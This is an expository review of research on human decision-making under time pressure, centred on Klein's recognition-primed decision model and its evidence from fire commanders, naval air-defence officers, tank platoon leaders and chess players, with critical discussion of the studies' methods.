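# Human decision-making under time pressure in naturalistic and military settings

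## What naturalistic decision research studies and why armies paid for it

Naturalistic decision-making (NDM) is the study of how experienced people decide in real working conditions, with little time, unclear goals, changing information and high stakes. Its subjects include fire commanders, naval officers, pilots, intensive-care nurses, air-defence crews and the staffs who write military plans. Researchers in the field date it from a workshop in Dayton, Ohio, in September 1989. The US Army paid for the workshop and had been the main funder of this kind of research for the previous four years. It funded the work because military sponsors had spent years on software meant to help officers choose between options, and most of it had failed to interest the officers.

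### The classical procedure

The software automated a method that most courses in decision theory taught. Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, calls it Rational Choice and gives it five steps: list the options, pick the criteria, score every option on every criterion, calculate the results, and take the option with the highest total. Usually each criterion also carries a weight, so the total for an option is

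total = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + …

In one real fire, a commander arrived at a four-storey apartment building, found the laundry chute alight in the basement, and sent crews to the lower floors to put the fire out from above. Then smoke started pouring from the eaves, so the fire must have reached the top. In *Decision Making in Action* (1993), which Klein, Orasanu and colleagues edited from the Dayton workshop, Judith Orasanu and Terry Connolly restate the commander's problem as a scoring exercise to show how badly that method fits it. The simplified version below has three options and invented scores out of ten.

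| Option | Occupants' lives (weight 0.5) | Crew safety (weight 0.3) | Property (weight 0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight the fire from the upper floors | 5 | 4 | 8 | 5.3 |
| Search and evacuate room by room | 9 | 5 | 2 | 6.4 |
| Stay outside and protect the neighbouring buildings | 1 | 9 | 4 | 4.0 |

The search scores highest, at (0.5 × 9) + (0.3 × 5) + (0.2 × 2) = 6.4. The real commander also switched to a search, but without scoring the options. The crews got everybody out, and the fire gutted the building.

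Anyone can check a table like this or dispute one line of it, which appeals to an organisation that has to justify its choices. But the result depends heavily on the weights. With a weight of 0.6 on crew safety and 0.2 on each of the other two, staying outside wins by 6.4 to 5.2. Schropfer, a US Army captain writing in *Army Chemical Review*, describes bad weighting as a common mistake among staffs, who often use such a table at the fifth step of the Army's formal planning process. Where outcomes are uncertain, the analyst can add probabilities by using a decision tree. Each option becomes a branch, every possible outcome gets a value and a probability, and the analyst chooses the branch with the highest probability-weighted sum.

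Comparing three options on three criteria takes nine scores and three weights. Orasanu and Connolly's fuller list for the apartment fire has six actions and five criteria, which takes thirty scores and five weights. At ten seconds each, those 35 judgments would take almost six minutes. By then the fire has moved and the first scores are out of date. In the same time, an aircraft flying at 450 knots would have come about 44 nautical miles closer.

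A computer helps less than one might expect because it takes over the arithmetic, which was never the slow part. In *An Interactive Computer Aiding System for Group Decision Making* (1978), the firm Perceptronics described groups that used its aid to build decision trees of more than 40 nodes in sessions of three to four hours. Perceptronics called the trials highly successful, and they may well have been for groups with that much time to decide.

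Klein does not dismiss the procedure. It succeeded in choosing a type of bullet for the Denver police, where the problem was stable and there was plenty of time and several parties to satisfy. The difficulty is time pressure. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) found only three relevant earlier experiments. In two of them, training in decision strategies improved performance when people had enough time, but there was no sign that it helped when time was short.

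### Why the Army changed course

Adelman, Donnell and colleagues, who worked on such aids for a decision-analysis contractor, wrote in *Issues in the Design and Evaluation of Decision-Analytic Aids* (1984) of the "historical failure of most decision aids to generate user enthusiasm". They explained this by the principle from behavioural psychology that immediate and certain effects govern behaviour more than delayed and uncertain ones. Using an aid immediately takes an officer's time, effort and attention in a stressful situation where time is already short. The benefit comes later and is uncertain, because bad luck can make even a sound decision look foolish. They proposed keeping the classical procedure but designing the aids with more care for the user's patience and involving users in building them.

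Klein's diagnosis was harsher. He argued that the procedure was wrong for most operational settings and that the aids built on it were brittle, meaning they helped less as problems grew more complex, when users most needed help. Both diagnoses come from interested parties. Adelman and colleagues made their living from decision analysis, while Klein ran a company that the Army paid for the alternative, and he wrote the 1997 report to show the Army what that alternative was worth. The two diagnoses are compatible, since a tool that demands thirty-five judgments during a fire is both slow and unrewarding.

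Army doctrine required staffs to compare several courses of action (plan options that say who does what, where and when). According to Klein, they usually worked out one plausible plan and then added a few "dummy" ones to comply. The habit has persisted through several editions of the manual. In *Risk-Decision Methodology*, Brender (2025), a retired major who taught the planning process, describes staffs used to producing one directed course of action "with two throwaways".

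In 1985 the basic research programme of the US Army Research Institute for the Behavioral and Social Sciences (ARI) began funding studies of what experienced people did in the field. One of the first was a set of interviews with city fire commanders about decisions that mostly took them less than a minute. Edgar Johnson, ARI's technical director, explained in the foreword to the 1988 report that ARI was working on automated aids for command staffs and that future aids would be based on knowledge properly drawn out of experts. The Army wanted to know what good officers already did before it built the next generation of aids.

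ARI also paid for research on weather forecasters, Army command-and-control officers and intelligence officers, and it brought the researchers together every year to review the work. The Dayton workshop grew out of this programme and drew just over thirty people from 25 to 27 September 1989. Some of the work discussed there was not new. Adriaan de Groot had studied chess grandmasters in the 1930s, and Jens Rasmussen had spent years studying the operators of nuclear plants, but the Army's funding allowed researchers like these to meet.

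Klein (2008), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, traces the Navy's interest to 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker and shot it down. The Navy then began a research programme on decisions under stress. The Army, Navy, Air Force and NASA jointly sponsored the second conference on naturalistic decision making, in 1994. Hoffman (2015), in *Accomplishments of Naturalistic Decision Making Research and Applications to Emerging Defense Challenges*, counts twelve conferences up to 2015 and names the British and Dutch defence ministries among the later backers.

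### What the field studies, and how

Orasanu and Connolly list eight features of the settings that interest NDM researchers:

- problems that someone has to work out before anyone can solve them
- uncertain information in a changing environment
- goals that shift, conflict or lack a clear definition
- a series of actions, each of which also brings back information
- time stress
- high stakes
- several people with a part in the decision
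- an organisation with its own goals and rules

Few settings have all eight factors at their worst, and the two authors say that the list is not a strict definition. They also require that the decision makers know the work well. Laboratory researchers had preferred novices, often students, because an unfamiliar task removes differences in experience, but NDM researchers want to study that experience.

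The value of experience depends on the task, so the case for trusting fast expert judgment applies only to certain kinds of work. Orasanu and Connolly report that decision researchers had found little advantage for expert clinical psychologists, college admissions officers or economic forecasters. Those jobs require combining a lot of data into a prediction, often without feedback on whether it came true, and a simple formula tends to do better. Experts do well when the task is to notice and interpret cues. For example, experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care could recognise the onset of a dangerous infection in premature babies 24 to 48 hours before laboratory tests confirmed it.

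The field also had to redefine "decision". Klein and colleagues began their fire study with the textbook definition, choosing one option from two or more, but found that the officers seldom saw themselves as choosing anything. They therefore studied decision points, moments when more than one course of action was possible, whether or not the person considered the others. This definition includes instant reactions, but it also gives researchers a lot of influence over what counts as a decision. When an officer could name no alternative, the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have done, and sometimes they suggested the options themselves.

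They used the critical-incident interview, adapted from the psychologist John Flanagan's work in the 1950s. The officer chose a recent, difficult incident and described it from beginning to end without interruption. The interviewers then drew up a timeline and went back over it, asking at each decision point what the officer saw and knew, what else might have been done, and how long the choice took. An interview lasted about two hours, and coding it took another three to seven. Klein's group later developed this into the Critical Decision Method, a form of cognitive task analysis, which identifies the cues, knowledge and inferences behind a job rather than its visible steps, as ordinary task analysis does. In one project that Klein describes, a team used such an analysis to redesign the screens of weapons directors aboard AWACS radar aircraft. After four and a half hours of practice, the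 directors performed about 20 percent better on the new screens than on the old ones, which they had used for more than a thousand hours.

Interviews are limited because people forget, tidy up their stories and have limited access to their own thinking. The fire study had no formal check on whether two coders would classify a decision the same way, and it presented the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for its model. A deeper problem is that NDM researchers commonly treat the expert's way of working as the standard, because many field decisions have no agreed right answer. This is reasonable for describing experts, but it cannot show how often they are wrong. That requires experiments with known answers or studies of accidents.

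### Speed, time pressure and stress

Discussions of decisions "under pressure" tend to conflate decision speed, time pressure and stress, which can vary separately. Decision speed is how long the person took to decide. Time pressure depends on how much time the situation allows compared with how much the task needs. Stress is the condition of the person, who may be frightened, exhausted or neither.

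Klein and colleagues rated each decision for both the time it took and the time available. Excluding one fire that burned for a week, 116 of their 134 decisions took less than a minute. Yet in 42 of the 134, the situation was stable or allowed perhaps minutes to choose, so at least 24 decisions were made in under a minute when more time was available. An experienced commander may decide fast because the answer is obvious, and treating speed as a sign of time pressure will miscount such cases.

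The researchers' measurements were rough. The officers found it hard to say how much time pressure they had been under, so the researchers largely inferred it from the timeline. The top grade on the four-point scale was "threatened loss of life", which measures danger as much as time. The decision times also left out the period in which the commander sized up the scene, which the researchers later admitted was often the most important part.

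Stress is even easier to confuse with a short deadline. Orasanu and Connolly list "time stress" as a single feature and treat personal stress as a consequence of it, which it often is. But an officer can be terrified with an hour left to decide, or experienced enough to stay calm with ten seconds. An extra minute helps someone who is short of time but may not help someone who hasn't slept for two days. An experiment that gives students a tight deadline in a quiet room tests time pressure but shows little about fear.

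### Who decides, and what help they get

The time available for a decision depends on the job. Operators, who sit at a radar console or control a weapon, usually have seconds or a few minutes for each contact. Commanders, who are responsible for a whole ship, unit or fire, can have just as little time, as when a ship's captain is under air attack, but their decisions commit people for much longer. The median fire in the 1988 study took two hours to contain. Staffs usually have hours or days to prepare plans for a commander, so they can at least attempt the classical procedure.

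Decision aids, software that helps a person decide, come in three broad kinds. When an unidentified aircraft approaches a warship, a status display plots its course and height and shows the evidence that it is hostile or harmless, leaving the conclusion to the crew. A recommendation aid proposes an answer, such as "hostile" or "engage", which the user may accept or reject. A planning aid produces a whole course of action, with ships, weapons and timings, for a commander or staff to approve.

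A decision aid may both speed judgment and degrade it, since a recommendation can halve the time a decision takes and still be wrong. Speed and accuracy therefore need separate measurements. In 1988, before most of the evidence existed, Klein and colleagues hypothesized that, under time pressure, people would either ignore aids that offered options or perform worse with them, while aids to situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next) would improve performance. They thought the effects might vary with the user's experience.

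## How experienced commanders choose a course of action in under a minute

In their 1985 fire study, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco expected that fire commanders with less than a minute to decide would compare only two options, because they would hardly have time to score a full list as the classical procedure requires. The researchers thought this hypothesis was radical, but it was too conservative, because the commanders had considered only one option in most of the decisions they described.

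The researchers interviewed 26 officers (sixteen chiefs, four captains and six lieutenants) with at least twelve years' service and an average of 23. The officers described 32 incidents, of which 29 were fires, two were rescues and one was a gas leak. The researchers had asked for incidents that were unusual or hard to command, because those were presumably where officers would agonise over a choice, if they ever did. The accounts contained 156 decision points, about five per incident, which the researchers sorted by how the officer had decided.

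| How the officer decided | All decisions | Under a minute | At one pumping-station fire | At all other incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the situation to a familiar type | 127 | 114 | 10 | 117 |
| Deliberately compared options | 18 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Constructed a new option | 11 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 156 | 122 | 22 | 134 |

So the officers matched in 81 percent of their decisions, and they made 78 percent of all their decisions in less than a minute.

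Officers matched a situation by recognizing it as a type they had met many times and knowing the usual response. The researchers had expected officers to recall particular past fires, but they did so in only three of the 127 cases. In one, a commander saw a billboard near the roof of a burning apartment building, remembered another billboard that had fallen off a roof, and moved the crowd back. Officers who had been to hundreds of house fires generally no longer remembered them individually.

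When officers deliberately compared options, each chose based on one consideration, such as safety or time. None scored several options on several criteria. One commander, who had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away, chose a hand ladder over what remained of the staircase because it was safer. Another decided not to break into an empty house near a gas leak because he disliked the public's image of firefighters as "ax-wielding morons". Five of these comparisons took less than a minute, so commanders can compare two options under a short deadline, though they probably don't have time to score options on weighted criteria.

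In the remaining eleven cases, the officer had to invent a solution. In one, a driver was trapped in a crashed car with jammed doors, and the crew shouted for the "jaws of life", the hydraulic tool normally used in such rescues. The officer in charge noticed that the crash had cut through the roof supports. He spent a few seconds imagining how his crew would push the roof off and lift the driver out, and went through it in his mind at least once more. He then ordered them to do it, and they got the driver out.

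### A fire outside everyone's experience

The pumping-station fire has its own column because it was so unlike the others. On a Christmas Eve with a wind chill of 40 below zero, a tank of crude oil ruptured at a rural pipeline site, and the burning oil flowed across a highway to another tank that held 96,000 barrels. Fire departments from six small towns arrived. They had no hydrants, little foam and no clear commander, and the men wore ski masks against the cold, which made them hard to identify. None of them had seen anything like it, and one chief said, "Our heads were like stone."

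They held meeting after meeting. They sprayed foam from a ladder truck on the highway, but the wind broke it up. They had a machine shop make special steel pipes to carry foam over the rim of the tank, but the heat burned the foam off. A team of supposed experts from an oil company climbed the tank and failed when their equipment froze. Then two men from a specialist firm arrived, assessed the fire, and knew at once what to do and where to get the equipment. The fire took a week to contain.

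The researchers counted this fire as three incidents, roughly one per day, and reported its 22 decisions separately. Those 22 included all nine decisions in the study that took more than five minutes. In twelve of the 22, the chiefs compared options or constructed new ones. Without this fire, the share of decisions made by matching rises from 81 to 87 percent.

The researchers published both sets of figures, and the fire supports their argument. Experienced firefighters resorted to slow, explicit comparison when they had no pattern to match, while the two specialists, who had one, didn't need to. The test is imperfect because the chiefs were also deciding as a committee and often had hours to do it. The researchers suspected that some of the deliberation came from working as a group.

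### The model, step by step

The researchers called their explanation the recognition-primed decision (RPD) model. In this model, an expert recognises the situation as typical, thinks of a typical action first, imagines carrying it out, and acts if they find no flaw. The researchers chose "primed" because recognition suggests the action without fully settling it. Klein (2008) describes the experience experts draw on as a repertoire of patterns.

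In a 1993 book he edited with colleagues, Klein lists four things an expert gets from recognising a situation: the cues that matter, expectations about what will happen next, realistic goals, and a typical action. His example is a laundry-chute fire in a four-storey apartment building, where the commander recognised two different situations within a few minutes.

| Product of recognition | When he saw the chute alight | When he saw smoke at the eaves |
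|---|---|---|
| Cues | How far the fire had climbed | The front stairway, as a way out |
| Expectancies | Crews could get above the fire in time | The fire might spread too fast to get everyone out |
| Goals | Put the fire out | Search and rescue |
| Typical action | Send hoses to the first and second floors | Stop fighting the fire, start the search and call a second alarm |

The front stairway hardly mattered to the commander until he recognised that he was dealing with a different kind of fire. He then immediately had a new course of action in mind, without comparing it with the old one.

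The whole model, as Klein set it out in 1997, amounts to this procedure:

1. Size up the situation. If it is familiar, go to step 3.
2. If it is unclear, or something has happened that shouldn't have, work out what is going on. Look for more information, or build a story that explains the evidence. If two explanations compete, build a story for each and keep the more plausible one.
3. Take the typical action for that kind of situation.
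4. If the action is obvious, or there is no time to examine it, carry it out.
5. Otherwise, imagine carrying it out here and now, and look for what would go wrong. If nothing does, act.
6. If there is a flaw, repair it. If that is impossible, drop the action and go back to step 5 with the next most typical one.
7. While acting, watch whether events go as expected. If they don't, go back to step 2.

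The model has three variants, depending on which steps the commander needs. In a simple match, which Klein thinks is probably the most common, the commander recognises the situation and acts. Diagnosis, which Klein included as a separate variant only later, adds step 2. Evaluation adds steps 5 and 6, in which the commander tests an action by mental simulation, imagining it being carried out to find what would go wrong.

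In every variant, the commander takes the first option that will do rather than looking for the best one, a strategy the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. This helps in an emergency because someone following the steps above nearly always has an action ready if time runs out, whereas someone filling in a scoring table has no answer until they finish the last sum.

During a rescue from a highway overpass, a commander evaluated four options, one after another, in less than a minute. A semi-conscious woman was hanging face down over the metal supports of a road sign while two firefighters held her arms and legs. The commander first thought of the standard rescue harness. It fastens from the front, and when he imagined turning her over, he saw that this would endanger her and his crew. Fastening it from behind would strain her back. Next he considered a different rescue strap, which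 had the same problem. He then thought of some unusual ways to attach that strap, but they were too complicated to talk the crew through. Finally he thought of a ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder. It would go on from behind and had only one buckle.

The woman slid out of the ladder belt because it was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, and she was slim and limp. A crew on a ladder just below caught her. The commander realised afterwards that he should have tied a rope to her wrists, but he had not thought of it because firefighters no longer saw rope as a rescue tool. He had imagined using the harness well enough to reject it, but he missed the flaw in the belt. Even a good mental simulation can only test the options a commander thinks of.

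Diagnosis can fail in a similar way. Klein's example is an Israeli general who had to judge a Libyan airliner that had strayed into Israeli-controlled airspace in 1973. The general was willing to believe it was a commercial flight off course, but the aircraft seemed to prepare to land and then turned away to the west. He tried and failed to imagine why an honest pilot would do that, and concluded that the flight was not legitimate. He ordered fighters to force it down. The crew were lost, and more than a hundred people died. Klein comments that even in hindsight it is hard to name a better decision strategy, but that seems too generous. The general treated his failure to think of an innocent explanation as evidence that there wasn't one, and a confused crew in an unfamiliar situation may do things that nobody on the ground would think of.

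### A fire that behaved wrongly

Commanders can use their expectancies to find out that their first reading of a situation was wrong. At a plastics factory, one officer in the 1985 study trained his hoses on what he took to be the source of a small fire. If he was right, the smoke should have turned whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. It didn't, so he concluded that the fire was burning further inside and went looking for it.

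In another case, the check may have saved several lives. A captain led his crew into the ground floor of a house where smoke was showing but no flames. In a back room, flames kept shooting up, and the crew sprayed them with water. The room stayed intensely hot however much water they used, and it was oddly quiet, which didn't fit the captain's experience of how fires behave. "The quietness got me," he told the interviewers. He had no idea what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The real fire was in the basement below, which explained why the water had no effect and why the room was both hot and quiet.

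The captain attributed it to a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues argue that he noticed a mismatch with the usual pattern and reacted before he could explain it. In terms of the procedure above, he reached step 7, found that events weren't going as expected, and acted without completing the diagnosis in step 2. He knew enough to act once he realized he had misunderstood the fire, even though he didn't know that it was burning in the basement. A new officer, with no firm idea of how fast a room ought to cool, would probably have kept spraying.

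The captain told this story ten years after the fire, and the researchers give two versions of it. In the main text, the captain and his crew leave and the floor collapses within a minute. In the longer account in the appendix, the captain stays behind because he thinks one of his men is missing, and has to jump out of a window when the floor of the next room gives way. Both versions include the heat and the quiet, but quiet is the kind of detail that someone might give more weight to after learning where the fire had been.

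### Doubts about the interviews

The 81 percent share for matching depends on what counts as a decision. The officers had more than one option in mind at only 28 of the 156 decision points, but they compared options at 16 of those 28, which is more than half. (The researchers' tables give 18 comparisons.) The researchers counted most of the other points as decisions because they worked out what else the officer could have done. That a veteran sees one course of action where an outsider sees three is still interesting. Counting decisions more generously would raise the share of matching, and counting only those the officers noticed would lower it sharply.

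Klein and colleagues reported in 1993 that the first fireground study had included trivial decisions, while a second counted only non-routine command decisions from difficult incidents. In the second study, experts used recognition in 58 percent of 48 decisions and novices in 46 percent of 33. The researchers deliberately coded against the model by counting any sign that an officer had contrasted two options, even briefly, as comparison. Experts relied on recognition more than novices did, as the model implies, but with so few decisions the gap could easily be chance. More importantly, the experts still did some comparing in about four out of ten of their hardest decisions, which fits poorly with Klein's later summary that comparison "rarely occurs" among experienced people.

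The decision times are also imprecise. Officers often said that they had decided "immediately", and the researchers recorded this as less than a minute. Eleven of the 32 incidents were more than three years old. The researchers mostly inferred the time pressure themselves, so the study cannot show that short deadlines make officers rely on recognition. A later study suggests that deadlines are not the cause and that experience matters more. In that study, experienced design engineers under no time pressure still relied on recognition for 60 percent of 51 difficult decisions.

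The 1985 study had no formal check on its coding, but in a later project by Klein's group, two coders agreed 87 to 94 percent of the time. Careless coding is therefore unlikely to explain the results. However, agreement between coders does not show that the officers remembered events accurately.

A more basic objection is that people may not know how they decide. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often explain their own mental processes confidently but wrongly. Klein and colleagues replied that they had asked officers what they saw, heard and thought at a given moment, rather than simply asking why. They had also started by probing for rules and deliberate comparison, and turned to other explanations only when the officers insisted that they hadn't worked that way, so the officers were not just telling the interviewers what they wanted to hear.

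Officers may be comparing options without being aware of it. Klein concedes that he cannot rule this out, but says that the burden of proof lies with anyone who claims it. That is a fair reply to someone who insists that every decision must involve comparison, even if unconscious. But nobody can observe an officer matching a fire to a stored pattern either, and the interviews are equally indirect evidence for pattern matching.

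The largest gap in the fire study is that nobody scored the decisions, although the researchers noticed errors of judgment in some cases and thought that commanders tended to keep fighting a fire for too long when they should have given up the building and saved its neighbours. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, argue that expertise should mean reproducible superior performance, and they warn against using a style of reasoning as the standard. The fire study had to use rank and years of service as a proxy for performance, so it does not establish whether a respected commander's first idea is a good one.

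### Is the first idea any good?

*Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, a page on Gary Klein's website, describes the model's "most critical assertion" as the claim that experience lets people come up with a plausible option first. If that were false, acting on the first option would be a bad habit. The claim is hard to test at a fire because nobody can go back and try the other options. It is easier to test in chess, where stronger players can judge each move.

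Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995), in *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*, asked 16 skilled players to think aloud about four difficult positions and recorded the first move each player mentioned, whether or not the player chose it. The positions came from games in which panels of grandmasters had already awarded points to every move they considered playable. Of the 124 legal moves across the four positions, 20 (16 percent) had earned points. Of the players' 64 first moves, 41 (64 percent) had earned points, compared with about ten expected if they had chosen at random.

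The first move a player thought of was about four times as likely to be acceptable as a random move. But random choice is a low bar, because most legal moves in a chess position are pointless and even a mediocre player would avoid many of them. Of the 64 first moves, 23 earned no points. A chess player who notices such a mistake can keep thinking, but a commander who makes a simple match has already given the order. Beating chance also doesn't show whether the first idea is better than the second or third, which someone needs to know before deciding to stop looking.

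In more recent chess experiments, the answer to that question depends on the player's skill. *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (Raab, Klenk and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 experiment with 34 players, some of them grandmasters. The quality of the moves players thought of fell from the first to the second to the third. Time pressure didn't lower the quality of the strongest players' moves.

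Raab and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 92 lower-rated players, recruited through the German Chess Association. Each player had 15 seconds to pick a move, 45 seconds to list others, and four more minutes to choose the best. This time the first move was not reliably better than the later ones, and players kept it as their final choice in only 37 percent of cases. Players with higher ratings also tended to list more alternatives, although the researchers had predicted they would list fewer, on the theory that experts need only one good idea.

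These were serious players with years of practice, yet their first ideas had no clear advantage over their later ones. This matters for the fire officers because fire commanders have no rating system. A chief with 23 years of service may be the equivalent of a grandmaster or of a decent club player, and there is no way to tell which from the interviews.

Even experts with a good first idea can benefit from more thought when there is time. In *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) gave expert players complex positions and varied how long they could think before choosing a move. According to *Is the power of intuition overrated*, from eSchool News (2012), the results favoured thinking over intuition. This is compatible with the RPD model, in which people examine their first option if they can, but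 it counts against the popular idea that experts should trust their gut.

*Skill-based differences in option generation in a complex task* (2011), a study of law enforcement officers, contrasts two accounts of what experts do well. In some models, successful people generate few options and usually take the first. Research on expert performance instead links success to the ability to generate relevant options and rank them while still assessing the situation. The commander on the overpass did something in between, generating four options in sequence without comparing them, though he would have done better with a fifth.

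### When to recognise and when to compare

Klein speculates that recognition suits experienced people who are short of time and face changing conditions and unclear goals. He suggests comparing options when people have plenty of time and little experience, or when the problem involves a lot of calculation. He also suggests it when they must justify the choice to others, settle a dispute between colleagues with different priorities, or find the best option rather than an acceptable one. One of his examples is buying a weapons system through a competition.

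Some data from Klein's group fit this list. In a study of teams that manage forest fires, recognition accounted for 56 percent of decisions about how to fight the fire but only 39 percent of organisational decisions, such as whether to relieve someone of command. A team would understandably compare options more carefully before removing a colleague. Klein also reports similar results from naval and army settings.

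Two of Klein's conditions conflict when the model is applied to air defence instead of firefighting. In his 1993 book with colleagues, Klein says that people tend to compare options when their information is abstract, in the form of letters and numbers, and to rely on recognition when they can perceive the situation directly. A fire commander can feel a roof going spongy underfoot, while a radar operator has symbols and numbers on a screen. Information of that kind favours comparing options, but the operator may have only a minute to decide, which favours recognition.

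He also warns against relying on recognition to predict what an enemy will do, since an enemy, unlike a fire, may try to deceive. This prediction requires searching for the worst thing the enemy might try, and someone who settles for the first plausible answer risks "tunnel vision and self-deception".

Novices under time pressure have no good way to choose, because they lack both the patterns to recognize a situation and the time to compare options. Klein thinks they would make mistakes in applying the formal procedure anyway. The recognition account leads to the hypothesis, put forward by Klein and colleagues in 1988, that under time pressure experienced commanders will benefit from aids to situation awareness, such as status displays, but not from lists of options. The account also implies that a single recommendation should help novices more than experts, because experts usually think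 of a workable option first.

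## How far the recognition account holds for military officers

*Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center* (Kaempf, Miller and Wolf, 1993) found that naval air-defence officers hardly compared options at all. AEGIS is the US Navy's radar and missile system for defending ships against air attack, and the Combat Information Center is the room where a cruiser's officers watch the traffic around the ship and direct its weapons. Yet Klein's own list of conditions implies that these officers should compare options more than fire commanders do, because their information reaches them as symbols and numbers on a screen.

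### Air defence at sea

Kaempf and colleagues interviewed 31 experienced AEGIS personnel using the Critical Decision Method, which had grown out of the fire studies. The interviews covered 14 real incidents from the fleet, which included 183 decisions. In 103 of these, the officers were working out what was going on, always in one of two ways. In feature matching, an officer compares a contact's behavior with that of kinds of contact familiar from experience. In story building, the officer puts together an explanation for the evidence, as in the diagnosis step of the recognition-primed decision (RPD) model. The officers also generated 95 percent of their options for action through recognition, and they compared several options in only 5 percent of their decisions about what to do.

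Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) give a finer breakdown in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*. They were designing displays for the research programme the Navy began after the Vincennes shoot-down, and they credit the figures to the same group of interviewers. Feature matching made up 87 percent of the officers' handling of information about the situation, and story building 12 percent. When choosing actions, commanders recognised a tactic that applied under the rules of engagement (the orders that say when a crew may use force) 94 percent of the time. In the other 6 percent, they worked out a more general strategy from past experience. This differs from comparing options, which Klein puts at less than 5 percent among the ships' commanding officers and tactical action officers.

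These percentages rest on few cases. Excluding the 103 judgments about the situation leaves 80 decisions, so 5 percent is four decisions. The researchers also relied on the officers' memories, as they had with the fire commanders.

The 94 percent figure shows that officers at sea seldom reconsider the usual response, but it doesn't show that experience alone taught them that response. A fire commander learns the usual response from fighting hundreds of fires, while a naval officer learns it partly from the ship's battle orders. Whoever wrote those orders may well have compared the options without time pressure.

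The orders can't settle which kind of situation the officer is in. In 1988, during the Iran–Iraq War, an AEGIS cruiser was escorting its unarmed flagship through the Persian Gulf when two Iranian F-4 fighters took off and began circling the end of their runway, coming closer with each circuit. The lead pilot then locked on to one of the ships with his fire-control radar, which pilots use before firing a missile. That counted as a hostile act, and the cruiser's captain would have had grounds to shoot.

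The captain tried to imagine an attacker behaving like this and couldn't. An attacker would be unlikely to fly in plain view. The Iranians also had trouble maintaining their radars and used them as little as possible, yet these pilots left theirs on even while flying away from the cruiser. The captain could explain all of this as harassment. He sent radio warnings, broke the radar lock, told the crew to watch for the sudden turn a pilot makes after releasing a missile, and decided how close the fighters could come before he would engage. Eventually the fighters left.

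One of the captain's officers meanwhile used mental simulation to reject firing chaff, an obvious precaution. Chaff is a cloud of metal strips that draws missiles off course. The cruiser lay between the fighters and the flagship it was protecting, and the officer realised that chaff might send a missile towards the flagship.

The captain reasoned much as the Israeli general had about the Libyan airliner in 1973. Each man tried to build a story around one explanation, failed, and adopted the other. The captain was apparently right, but the general was wrong. It helped that the captain prepared for being mistaken and had time to wait while the fighters came closer. Since the same method produced both results, how often officers use it is not evidence of how often it works.

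Simulator tests give a better idea of the errors. Morrison and colleagues describe baseline tests in which experienced Navy teams handled crowded, ambiguous traffic close to shore. These teams also relied mostly on feature matching followed by a preplanned response, and they occasionally lost track of the situation. Some kept their first assessment of a contact regardless of new information. Others judged a contact by old intelligence or by what a similar one had done. They also misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and mixed up track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, which can lead an officer to recognise a situation from the wrong aircraft's features.

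### Tank platoons, brigade staffs and other replications

In *Decision Making in Armored Platoon Command*, Brezovic, Klein and Thordsen studied the army's student tank platoon leaders during exercises. A researcher rode in the tank with the student and the trainer who was grading the student, so all three saw events from the same position. This removed one weakness of the fire interviews, in which only the officer could say what had happened. The team identified and asked about 57 decision points.

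In the 1993 book he edited with colleagues, Klein counts 55 decisions from this study and classes 42 percent of them, about 23, as recognition. The platoon leaders were cadets in their first ten days of training. Klein takes the low share as a sign that people with less experience compare options more often, which fits the difference between novice and expert fire commanders. His reading is reasonable, but his table doesn't include experienced tank commanders, so the study can't show that the cadets would have compared options less as they gained experience.

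By 1997, Klein was writing that the RPD model accounted for between 50 and 95 percent of decisions by experienced personnel. This is not a range for soldiers, though readers could easily take it as one because his list of studies includes tank platoon leaders and brigade-level planners. The tank platoon leaders were inexperienced cadets whose share fell outside the range, and the other groups on the list are firefighters and design engineers. The highest share in the 1993 table is 80 percent, so the 95 percent probably comes from the brigade planners, the only group the later list adds.

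If planning staffs do rely on recognition, that is odd, because they have hours to plan, several branches with competing priorities, and a commander to convince. According to Klein, all of these should favour comparing options. One possible explanation is that staffs habitually work out a single plausible plan and add dummy alternatives, which would count as recognition however much time they had.

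Klein also cites simulated exercises with British Army officers and with US Navy electronic warfare technicians, and says that both groups rarely compared options formally. Pascual and Henderson carried out the British work for the Defence Research Agency, which had spent four years studying how command staffs decide in controlled simulations. Because researchers can watch decisions in a simulation instead of asking about them years later, the pattern is less likely to be just an artefact of how Klein's group interviewed people.

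In a more recent review for the US Army, *Aviation Decision Making and Situation Awareness Study*, Roth, Klein and Ernst (2021) conclude more cautiously that experts often perform by recognition, and that decisions can come from intuition, deliberation or both. (This Klein is Devorah Klein, not Gary.) Their conclusion is easier to defend than the claim that experienced people hardly ever compare options, because the experts in Gary Klein's second fire study often did.

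### From a description to a planning procedure

In 1993, Klein advised against teaching the RPD process because it described what people already did. He wanted armies to train officers in recognising situations, explaining their assessments to others and imagining how a plan would unfold. Within a few years, however, he was helping to turn RPD into a procedure.

Klein's collaborator was John F. Schmitt, a former Marine officer. Schmitt's memoir, ShadowBox Training's *RPD*, tells how he came to the idea. By the time he became a captain, he was sure that the formal planning process was "not the answer", but he didn't know what was. In 1990 he read an article by Klein in the Army's journal *Military Review* that put his objections into words.

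In Schmitt and Klein's recognition planning model, the commander sizes up the situation and settles early on one course of action. The staff then works out the details, war-games the plan to find its flaws, fixes them, and writes the orders. If the plan fails in the war game, the staff reconsiders. Under the formal process, by contrast, the staff war-games several courses of action before the commander decides.

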